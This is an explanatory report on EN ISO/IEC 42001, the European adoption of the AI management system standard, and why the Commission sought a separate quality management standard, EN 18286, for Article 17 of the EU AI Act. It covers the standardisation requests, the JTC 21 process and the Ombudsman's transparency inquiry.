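# EN ISO/IEC 42001: the European adoption of the AI management system standard and its place under the EU AI Act

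## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and how a standard gains legal effect in the EU

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, processes and controls an organisation uses to govern its AI. It has also been a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, since March 2026, but this gives it no legal effect under the EU's AI Act. A different European standard, EN 18286:2026, does have legal effect under the Act because the European Commission published its reference in the Official Journal of the European Union. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the publication date as 14 October 2026. A company that follows EN 18286 has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

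The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or law enforcement, and those in certain regulated products. Article 17 requires companies that provide such systems to run a quality management system. This differs from an AI management system in who must have one and in its legal effect, though both consist largely of written procedures and assigned responsibilities.

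### The AI management system of ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). Their joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, wrote it. Any organisation that provides or uses products or services that rely on AI may use the standard, whatever its size or sector. According to *ISO/IEC 42001* by the Estonian standards body EVS, the intended users include both organisations that develop AI systems and those that only manage systems from third parties. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can therefore apply the standard, as can the software's maker.

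The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same numbers and titles as those in other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. ISO calls this shared layout the "harmonized structure", a term unrelated to harmonised standards in EU law.

iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* gives the wording. Under clause 4 the organisation works out its context: the laws and expectations it faces, the purpose of its AI systems, and its own role towards each of them (provider, developer, customer and so on). It then draws the boundaries of the management system and writes them down. Clause 5 places duties on top management, which must adopt an AI policy, supply resources and assign responsibilities. Clause 6, on planning, holds the rules on risk and also requires the organisation to set objectives for its AI. Clause 7 covers support,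 for example staff competence and the control of documents. In clause 8 the organisation puts its plans into operation. Clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, audit itself and bring the findings before management, and clause 10 to correct failures and keep improving the system.

Clause 6 introduces most of what is specific to AI. The organisation first sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. In the risk assessment, it identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives and analyses their possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies. It estimates how likely the risks are where possible, compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first. The method must produce comparable results when assessments are repeated. The standard sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so two companies with similar systems can set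 different thresholds and both conform.

In the next step, risk treatment, the organisation chooses how to respond to each risk and determines which controls it needs. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk. The organisation then compares its chosen controls with Annex A, a reference list of 38 controls, to check that it has not missed a necessary one. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls. The result is a treatment plan, and the designated management must approve both the plan and any remaining risk.

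An organisation may leave out Annex A controls that it does not need and add others of its own design, but it must produce a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. For example, a firm that buys a finished tool for sorting job applications and trains no models itself might exclude the controls on developing AI systems because its risk assessment gave no reason for them, while keeping those on responsible use of AI and on dealings with suppliers. An organisation can also justify an exclusion on the ground that no external rule requires the control. The statement is probably the most informative document in the management system for an auditor or a customer, because it records which controls the organisation decided to leave out.

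Clause 6 also requires an AI system impact assessment, a formal, documented process by which the organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses effects on individuals, groups and societies. It overlaps with the risk assessment, and the standard allows the organisation to use the findings of one in the other. The risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives, while the impact assessment starts from the people the system affects, such as the applicants the sorting tool rejects.

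An organisation can do all this on its own, or it can have its system certified. Certificates come from certification bodies rather than ISO. These bodies issue them after an audit, and national accreditation bodies confirm that the certification bodies are competent. The sponsored listings in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* include BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV, which have British, French and Norwegian accreditation respectively. A certificate means that the auditors found that the management system meets the standard's requirements within the scope the organisation has set, which may cover only part of a company. It does not certify that any particular AI system is safe or lawful. As EVS points out, the standard does not replace laws or regulations, though it can help an organisation to meet them.

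### The quality management system of Article 17

Article 17 applies to a much smaller group, the providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The system does not have to be sold. *prEN 18286*, the draft of EN 18286 from the Greek standards body ELOT, gives the example of a company that puts a system into service by building it in-house and deploying it for internal use. A company that only uses someone else's high-risk system has other duties under the Act, but Article 17 does not apply to it.

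The official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* requires a system that "ensures compliance with this Regulation", in the form of written policies, procedures and instructions. Paragraph 1 lists thirteen aspects that it must cover at least:

- Points (a) and (e) concern the route to compliance. The provider needs a regulatory strategy, which includes conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and the handling of later modifications. It must also list the technical specifications and standards it will apply.
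- Points (b), (c) and (d) deal with engineering: procedures for design and its verification, for development and quality control, and for tests before, during and after development, with their frequency.
- Point (f) covers data management, from acquisition and labelling to storage and retention.
- Point (g) brings in the risk management system that Article 9 of the Act requires.
- Points (h) and (i) apply once the system is in use. The provider must monitor it on the market and have procedures for reporting serious incidents.
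- Points (j) and (k) require arrangements for communicating with authorities, customers and other parties, and for keeping records.
- Points (l) and (m) concern the organisation itself: its resources, including security of supply, and a framework that makes management and staff answerable for everything on the list.

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would recognise some of these points. Others, such as reporting incidents to authorities, exist only because the Act requires them. The Commission requested a separate standard because it found that the international standard's goals and definitions did not align with Article 17.

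Under the remaining paragraphs, implementation must be proportionate to the provider's size, but the required level of protection stays the same. Proportionality applies in particular to small and medium-sized enterprises and, since a 2026 amendment, to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown that category. Providers that already run a quality management system under sectoral EU law may build the thirteen aspects into it. Financial institutions can largely rely on their existing governance rules, except for risk management, market monitoring and incident reporting.

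The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. Its recitals cite the late arrival of standards as one reason for amending the Act. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### CEN, CENELEC and JTC 21

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC), both private organisations, write most European standards. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including several outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, every member must give it the status of a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict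 with it. EN ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore sold in Estonia as EVS-EN ISO/IEC 42001 and in Slovenia as SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee for artificial intelligence, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, and experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 identifies and adopts international standards, particularly those of SC 42, and writes its own where European law or needs require them. It adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as EN ISO/IEC 42001 and wrote EN 18286 itself.

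Adoption rests on agreements between European and international standards organisations, such as the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, which allow a European standard to take over an international text in full. CEN and CENELEC approved the ISO/IEC text "without any modification", according to the endorsement notice in EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. In such cases, their members vote on whether to adopt the standard, and its wording does not change. A company working in Europe and elsewhere can therefore follow a single text. But that text was written in 2023 for worldwide use, and it contains nothing that addresses particular articles of the EU AI Act, which dates from 2024.

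### From the Commission's request to the presumption of conformity

A standard that is to have legal effect goes through a longer process, which begins with a standardisation request. In it, the Commission tells the standards bodies which legal provisions need support and by when. For the AI Act, it issued request M/593 in 2023 and M/613 in 2025. The Commission's Q&A page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management systems.

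Once CEN and CENELEC have accepted the request, JTC 21 and its working groups draft the text. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that drafters must choose their verbs carefully, because "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The draft also needs an Annex ZA, a table that maps its clauses to the provisions of the law. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine that mapping. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as counsellors and observers, but do not draft the text.

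National standards bodies then comment and vote on the draft at the enquiry, and accept or reject the final text at the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard after that, but it still has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission first assesses whether the standard reflects the law accurately. If it is satisfied, it adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Bisconti and Galisai stress that the legal effect comes from this step, called the citation, and not from the standard itself.

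Article 40 of the Act sets out the effect. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 40*, high-risk systems that conform to cited standards "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the legal requirements, but only to the extent that the standards cover them. In the European Commission's account, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which can still disprove conformity. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, has therefore slightly overstated the effect in describing manufacturers who rely on cited standards as automatically compliant in the eyes of the law. The presumption still helps providers considerably, because they need not defend a method they devised themselves point by point.

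The wording of Article 40 does not clearly cover quality management. Its first paragraph grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which concern the AI systems themselves, whereas Article 17 is in Section 3, among the duties of providers. A passage added by the Digital Omnibus mentions a presumption for both sections, but in connection with standards that serve both the AI Act and EU product law. The Commission has nevertheless acted as if a quality management standard could give rise to the presumption. It requested such a standard and cited the result in October 2026.

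### European, harmonised and cited standards

Much confusion about ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe comes from mixing up three terms. A European standard is any standard adopted by CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart, ETSI. The prefix EN indicates only this status. A harmonised standard is a European standard adopted at the Commission's request so that companies can use it to apply EU harmonisation law. A cited harmonised standard is one whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, and only a cited standard gives rise to the presumption of conformity.

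EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 is a European standard, but not a harmonised one. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for EN 18286, links that standard to the AI Act and to requests M/593 and M/613. The same catalogue's entry for EN ISO/IEC 42001 shows no such link. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) correctly presented EN 18286 in July as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, but the standard went some months without being cited in the Official Journal, so a provider who followed it that summer could not yet invoke the presumption of conformity.

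A standard's ISO origin does not in itself prevent it from gaining legal effect in the EU. EN ISO 20387, on biobanks (collections of biological samples), was at first a European standard without citation because it had no annex linking it to the law. CEN added the annex in a 2024 amendment. The European Commission then assessed the amended standard, found that it met the Commission's request and decided to publish its reference. Unlike EN ISO 20387, EN ISO/IEC 42001 has neither a Commission request behind it nor a mapping to the law that has passed the Commission's assessment.

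All of these standards are voluntary, even the cited ones. Providers of high-risk systems must have a quality management system, but they may build it without following these standards. Under point (e) of Article 17(1), a provider that does not apply the relevant harmonised standards in full must set out the other means by which its AI system will meet the requirements. The provider must then prove for itself that those means are adequate.

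The procedure may soon change. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation, summarised in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The regulation would set clearer deadlines, allow greater use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions, and give free access to standards developed under EU law. The Commission expects the average time for developing a standard to fall from six years to four. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed. The proposed regulation also contains transparency rules, but the European Parliament and the Council have yet to examine it.

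## Why the Commission asked for a separate standard, 2021 to mid-2025

The Commission did not rule out international standards when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *AI Standardisation Landscape* (Nativi and De Nigris, 2021), a survey from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, explained that CEN and CENELEC could already adopt an ISO or IEC text and offer it as a harmonised standard in response to a request. An international standard was therefore a possible way to meet the Act's quality management duty when CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021. By mid-2025, JTC 21 was writing its own standard instead, and the Commission had set strict conditions on any use of ISO and IEC texts.

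### The first request, M/593

The Commission began work on its request long before the Act was final. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*, the Commission issued a first draft on 20 May 2022 and hoped to have standards ready when the Act applied, which it then expected around the end of 2024. A later version, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), already listed quality management for providers as one of ten subjects and specified that the standard should include post-market monitoring (tracking an AI system's performance after its sale).

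The 2022 draft also allowed CEN and CENELEC to adopt ISO and IEC standards, but only if they adapted the standards to EU law. The draft set this condition a year before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001.

The Commission adopted the final request, M/593, on 22 May 2023. *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the quality management item as a standard for providers to implement within their organisations, with particular consideration for small and medium-sized ones. A related item covered conformity assessment, including assessment of the quality management system. CEN and CENELEC had until 30 April 2025 to deliver. CMS understood that they intended to use ISO standards as far as possible, and doubted that they could meet the deadline otherwise, since most standards take three to four years to develop.

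These dates do not quite fit the European Commission's stated reason for requesting a new standard, which is that ISO/IEC 42001 does not match Article 17. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, seven months after the Commission's request, M/593. The Commission therefore cannot have based the request on the finished text, although its researchers had examined a draft. The stated reason better fits JTC 21's later decision about whether the new international standard could serve as the requested one.

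### JTC 21 starts its own standard

Some lawyers initially expected that ISO/IEC 42001 could become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. DLA Piper's *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (11 January 2024) predicted that CEN and CENELEC would adopt it and that it would "therefore" gain that status. CEN and CENELEC did adopt it, but it did not become a harmonised standard.

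The Commission made its doubts public on 30 May 2024, in a webinar. The slides, the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), list four problems with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to managing AI risk:

- Their objectives and terminology differ from the Act's, for example in the definition of risk.
- They focus on organisations and pay limited attention to products.
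- They consist largely of guidance and contain few requirements.
- They leave gaps in the technical coverage of the Act's requirements.

The complaint about guidance fits ISO/IEC 23894 much better than ISO/IEC 42001, whose clauses 4 to 10 contain requirements that auditors can check. The slides do not distinguish between the two standards, so they slightly overstate the case against ISO/IEC 42001.

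By September 2024 JTC 21 had adopted a new work item for a quality management standard "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The same issue reproduced JTC 21's internal dashboard of 31 August, which listed the new standard as already in drafting. The dashboard also had an entry for adopting ISO/IEC 42001, with the note "Will not be harmonised by the EC." The committee had approved the adoption, with Belgium voting against, but had yet to decide whether it was still needed.

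That note records the committee's understanding of the Commission's position, not a Commission decision. Still, it shows that JTC 21 was treating the two standards as separate projects more than a year before either completed the European process. JTC 21 also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the specific European context, so it was not singling out ISO/IEC 42001.

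### What the Joint Research Centre found

The JRC wrote most of the published analysis behind the Commission's position. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) compared the standards that JTC 21 was considering with the requirements of the proposed Act. It concluded that international standards partly covered these requirements and that planned European standards would fill many of the gaps. The report appeared five days before M/593.

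The following year's assessment of ISO/IEC 42001 was more critical. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a Joint Research Centre policy brief published after the Act entered into force, describes the standard as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act. The brief still finds some of the standard's technical and organisational clauses relevant, and suggests that a new quality management standard could refer to them.

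These judgements are not fully independent of one another. Josep Soler Garrido led the 2023 analysis, presented the four problems at the webinar and is the first-named author of the brief, which cites the webinar for its verdict on ISO/IEC 42001. The brief also states that the views in it do not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position. The Commission has given its reasons only briefly in public, so they are worth testing against what the standard and the Act require.

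### Organisations and AI systems

The AI Act follows the model of EU product safety law, such as the rules for toys, machinery and medical devices. In such law, "quality" means the level of safety and other public objectives that the law pursues. A provider's quality management system is one of several measures intended to ensure that each product on the market meets that level.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a different purpose. According to *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a July webinar by the British standards and certification body BSI, ISO/IEC 42001 gives assurance about an organisation and its management system, while EN 18286 gives assurance about the regulatory conformity of a defined set of AI systems. BSI sells certification services and promoted them at the webinar, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need both standards.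 However, its description of the difference agrees with the Commission's.

Suppose a company makes a tool for sorting job applications, which is high-risk under the Act, and also runs an internal chatbot for IT questions. It can limit its ISO/IEC 42001 management system to the chatbot and obtain a certificate that does not cover the sorting tool. Even if the system covers both, the certificate does not confirm that the sorting tool meets the Act's requirements for data, human oversight or accuracy.

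ISO/IEC 42001 does require impact assessments of AI systems, and its Annex A includes controls on how a company develops them. But the standard does not require the company to show that any of its systems complies with the Act. The Commission's objection on this point is sound and probably its most important one.

### Two meanings of risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Commission's slides contrast this with the definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on an expected result, where the effect can be good or bad. The JRC makes a similar distinction between existing international standards, which tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, and the Act, which protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

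The difference can change what a company does. If the sorting tool wrongly rejects older applicants, the Act focuses on how likely this is and how badly it affects them. A company that starts from its own objectives may record the same fault as a risk to its reputation and weigh it against the money the tool saves.

Article 9 of the Act leaves less room for such trade-offs. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. They must then take measures against the risks they cannot eliminate, and give the companies using the system the necessary information and, where appropriate, training. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

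ISO/IEC 42001 reduces the contrast because its risk assessment and impact assessment both cover consequences for individuals and societies. A company that makes protecting applicants one of its AI objectives could arrive at much the same measures as under Article 9, but the standard does not require it to.

According to the Commission's slides, the Act's definition of risk agrees with ISO Guide 51, which deals with safety, so the disagreement is not with ISO as a whole. ISO has separate traditions of product safety and organisational management, and ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the second.

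### Optional controls and legal duties

ISO/IEC 42001 allows a company to leave out Annex A controls if it justifies the omission, but Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to cover every aspect it lists.

For example, Werry, Ridgway and colleagues (2024) report in *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* that the JRC's 2023 analysis found only limited coverage of logging and record-keeping in ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard treats both as optional risk controls. The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. JTC 21 is addressing logging mainly in other standards, so this gap alone would not have disqualified ISO/IEC 42001 as a quality management standard. However, Article 17 does require systems for keeping records.

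This objection is weaker than it appears, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to take account of the laws that apply to it. A provider subject to the AI Act could hardly justify leaving out a control by saying that no external rule requires it, and a competent auditor would probably object.

But a presumption of conformity benefits every company that follows the standard, including one that does only the minimum. The Commission therefore has to judge the standard by what its text requires, not by what a conscientious company would do with it. JTC 21 could in principle have solved the problem by making certain controls mandatory in a modified European version, but it would have had to write new text for duties that are missing altogether.

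### Article 17 point by point

BSI's webinar included a table of duties that, in the speakers' view, existing standards do not fully cover. For ISO/IEC 42001 it gives the following picture:

| Duty under Article 17 | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers, according to Naderi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Strategy for compliance, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for processes, with controls that a company can select |
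| Data management | Annex A controls that a company can select |
| Post-market monitoring | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that check conformity) | Nothing |

The empty entries all concern duties that depend on a particular law. A provider can report a serious incident only if the law specifies what counts as serious and which authority receives the report. These rules differ between countries, so an international standard could not cover them in detail. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may well have a good internal procedure for incidents but would still have to add the European reporting duty.

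The difference is subtler for post-market monitoring. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation checks whether its management system is working, for instance through internal audits, while the Act requires the provider to track how the AI system performs once customers are using it. If the sorting tool becomes less accurate after a client changes its application form, the provider could pass every internal audit and still miss the problem.

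The table omits several points of Article 17 for which ISO/IEC 42001 has obvious counterparts, such as resources and the responsibilities of management and staff. Another BSI table, which compares the standard with EN 18286, covers these areas and rates the overlap as "High" for scope, documents, management responsibility, planning, support, and evaluation and improvement. Naderi and colleagues mark these ratings as their own assessment and explain neither the scale nor the method. The rating for planning looks generous, because the planning clause of ISO/IEC 42001 contains the approach to risk that the Commission criticised.

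Claims that the two standards overlap by 70 or 80% warrant caution. The Commission's slides and the JRC's brief give no percentage for the overlap, and BSI gives only its ratings. The percentages in BSI's slides estimate how much of EN 18286 is usable for providers whose systems are not high-risk. About 47% is usable as it stands, 37% with some reinterpretation, and 16% hardly at all.

These figures appear to be counts of clauses, so they don't reflect how much each clause matters. The 16% includes the clauses on compliance strategy, technical documentation and post-market monitoring. A company could already satisfy four-fifths of the clauses and still lack most of what makes the standard useful under the Act.

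### The case for the international standard

EU policy favours international standards. The Commission says on its Q&A page that European standardisation relies on them by preference, and under the Act, standards bodies must take existing ones into account where they are consistent with EU values and rights. JTC 21's dashboard describes international work as the basis for the committee's projects "wherever possible", to limit divergence and save time.

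This preference makes practical sense. A company that sells AI in Europe, Japan and the United States would rather maintain one management system, with one set of documents and one round of audits, than two. If the EU requires something different from the rest of the world, large companies face extra costs, and small ones may struggle to follow both standards at all.

Law firms told companies that their existing work would still be useful. Werry and colleagues expected those that already complied with ISO/IEC 42001 to be able to use that work towards complying with the Act. This claim is more modest than DLA Piper's and has proved more accurate. BSI similarly considers that a mature AI management system provides most of the management framework that EN 18286 requires, but finds the two least compatible in controls on individual products.

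Another argument for adopting existing international standards was that it could save time. As the JRC acknowledged, writing a standard from scratch can take a long time. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to the Commission. The JRC attributed the slow progress partly to disputes over which new projects to start and what they should cover. Using ISO/IEC 42001 would probably have shortened the discussion of management responsibilities and documentation. It would have saved little time on compliance strategy or incident reporting, because JTC 21 would have had to write those requirements anyway.

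As a compromise, the JRC proposed a separate standard that would draw on the international one where useful. JTC 21 took a similar view, describing the new project on its dashboard as one that "complements, and builds on" ISO/IEC 42001 and other ISO/IEC standards. The draft later published by ELOT includes an annex showing how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001. This helps companies reuse their procedures, but they still do not have a single standard for every market.

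### The replacement request, M/613

Once the Act was law, the Commission had to update its request, M/593, which referred to the Act as a proposal and set a deadline that was no longer realistic. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), from January, would have amended M/593. The Commission instead replaced it with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613, which kept the same ten subjects.

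The wording on international standards became stricter between the two versions. The January draft allowed harmonised standards to rely on ISO or IEC texts on condition of compatibility with the Act. The final decision still allows this in principle, but adds that standards for the AI Act "should not be based on such international standards unless" they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions, objectives and obligations. The Commission had pointed to differences on most of these in its criticism of ISO/IEC 42001.

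M/613 requires quality management specifications that cover every element of Article 17. The specifications should also help to cover the technical documentation required by Article 11, for which the Commission requested no separate standard. The drafters must take account of the costs for small and medium-sized enterprises.

Other rules in M/613 affect how far JTC 21 could rely on ISO/IEC 42001. A harmonised standard may not contradict the Act's definitions. If a definition differs, the standard must point this out and state that the Act's version prevails. ISO/IEC 42001's concept of risk includes favourable outcomes, and it is debatable whether this merely differs from the Act's concept or contradicts it.

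M/613 also does not allow JTC 21 to claim that a clause covers legal requirements if the clause only refers to another standard that addresses them. JTC 21 could therefore not claim to cover all of Article 17 with a short supplement instructing providers to apply ISO/IEC 42001 and add a few European duties. It could borrow ideas from the international standard, but it had to set out the necessary requirements in its own text.

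M/613 still allowed a standard to cover only some of the legal requirements, provided that it listed the ones it did not cover. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 could have listed them. But providers would then have had no standard for some of the duties most specific to the Act, and CEN and CENELEC would still have had to give the Commission a text covering Article 17 in full. The new deadline for all ten subjects was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted the decision.

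## Two standards pass through the same committee, October 2025 to July 2026

JTC 21 missed the deadline of 31 August 2025. Its quality management standard was still a draft, prEN 18286, when CEN and CENELEC sent it to enquiry on 30 October. On 20 November they also sent ISO/IEC 42001 to enquiry, for adoption as a European standard. Both projects belonged to JTC 21's Working Group 2 on operational aspects.

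### The adoption of ISO/IEC 42001

National standards bodies received the December 2023 ISO/IEC edition unchanged, including its original cover. The copy from iTeh Standards has Annexes A to D but no Annex ZA, and it does not cite any EU law or Commission request.

The German standards body DIN took public comments until 12 February 2026, twelve weeks after the enquiry opened. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) is dated 18 March 2026, with no separate approval date. CEN and CENELEC presumably approved it in the five weeks between those dates, which would leave little time for a separate formal vote.

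Identical national editions now exist in the United Kingdom (BS EN), the Netherlands (NEN-EN), Ireland (I.S. EN), Sweden (SS-EN) and Spain (UNE-EN), among others. No member can keep a national standard for AI management systems that contradicts this one. A German translation also exists, according to *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* on the consultancy blog Dr. Datenschutz.

Adoption places no duty on companies. Those already certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 face the same requirements as before, because the European edition contains the same text. Adoption also has little to do with EU law. The United Kingdom has left the EU, but its standards body had to publish a British edition because it is still a member of CEN.

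### A faster procedure for the AI Act standards

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met on 14–16 October 2025 and agreed on exceptional measures to have the main AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21 was to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on these drafts before the enquiry. If the enquiry on a standard was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately after publication.

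National bodies use the enquiry to point out technical faults, but under this shortcut a standard could be published, and later gain legal effect, with known faults still in it. CEN and CENELEC called the measures temporary and stressed that the enquiry remained open to all.

The Commission had urged them to deal with the delays. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act. The Commission later reported that the officials had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. It considered issuing guidance to fill the gaps, but did not plan to write common specifications, the technical rules it may adopt itself when standards are missing or inadequate.

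EN 18286 went to a formal vote in the end instead of taking the shortcut. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue record in CEN's *EN 18286* (2026). The record does not give the result, but the members must have accepted the text, because CEN approved the standard on 12 July. CEN probably held the vote because the drafters had changed the text after the enquiry. BSI's webinar still listed the standard as unpublished on 21 July, and CEN-CENELEC announced its publication at the end of the month.

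### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, an NGO that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, while JTC 21 was still preparing the draft. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September. The NGO objected that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC disclose who sits on JTC 21 and whose interests they represent. It also criticised the secrecy of minutes and working documents, and argued that big technology companies dominated the work. Earlier that year, Euronews (2025) had found that civil society made up only 9% of JTC 21's members.

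The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the process and check the results, but said that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. Seven of its officials were following JTC 21's work. The Commission planned to assess the finished AI standards with its own experts and those of the JRC, although it can use outside consultants.

On secrecy, the Commission relied on a 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which gave the public a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the judgment does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. In its view, releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission also rejected the organisation's proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules ban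 conflicts of interest and would therefore exclude companies that make AI systems.

The two sides also disagreed about who drafts the standards. The Commission cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The 9% figure covers civil society alone, so the questionnaire does not refute it. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot properly check either figure. This supports the complaint about transparency.

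The claim of industry dominance is harder to judge for EN 18286. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association representing small companies, chairs Working Group 2, and trade unions and consumer groups take part in JTC 21. But a chair does not decide the text alone, and the Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the cost and length of the process.

The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring role but left important questions about transparency open. The Court had not decided whether the public also had a right to see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

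The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that standards undergo a meaningful review before the Commission approves them. She nevertheless suggested several ways to encourage CEN and CENELEC to be more transparent. By then EN 18286 had been on sale for about four months, so her suggestions can only affect later standards and revisions.

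### Quality as compliance with the law

EN 18286 gives "quality" an unusual meaning. In ISO 9000, the vocabulary behind ISO 9001, quality is the degree to which something meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. The October 2025 draft from ELOT redefines it as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. (The clause numbers below are those of this draft, because some changed in the final text.)

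The drafters also deleted the words "degree of" from the definition, so an AI system either has quality or lacks it. A tool that sorts job applications lacks quality in the sense of EN 18286 if it does not allow proper human oversight, even if it is fast and cheap and the recruiter is delighted with it.

The scope also works differently than in ISO/IEC 42001. Under clause 4.3, the provider determines which AI systems its quality management system covers and sets boundaries, for example by location, department or product. A company that makes the sorting tool and also runs an internal chatbot would include the tool and could leave out the chatbot. It could also leave out another high-risk system, but then it could not rely on the standard for that system. When the company adds a system or substantially modifies one, it must consider whether its processes still fit (clause 10.4).

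Naderi and colleagues divide the standard into two layers. Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 concern the organisation and resemble ISO/IEC 42001. Clauses 8 and 9 cover the life cycle of each AI system and are closest to ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices.

### The organisational clauses

Clause 4 of the draft requires the provider to have a strategy for complying with the law. For each of the Act's main requirements, such as data governance or human oversight, the provider may choose to use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. If it uses other standards or its own solution, it must justify the choice and produce objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI-enabled fall detectors that develops its own solution from a detailed risk assessment.

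The provider must also document the quality management system itself. This documentation applies to all the AI systems covered, while each system has its own technical file. The provider must write the quality management documentation for auditors, in an official EU language, and keep it available to the authorities.

Under clause 5, top management adopts a quality policy and assigns responsibilities. One role must be accountable for overseeing risk management and approving risk control measures. A provider may outsource tasks but remains responsible for them.

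Clause 6, on planning, covers what could stop the quality management system from working, such as a shortage of experts or a supplier that withholds information. Clause 8 covers the risks an AI system poses to people, and the draft includes a note against confusing the two. The planning clause of ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, covers both the management system and the effects of AI on people.

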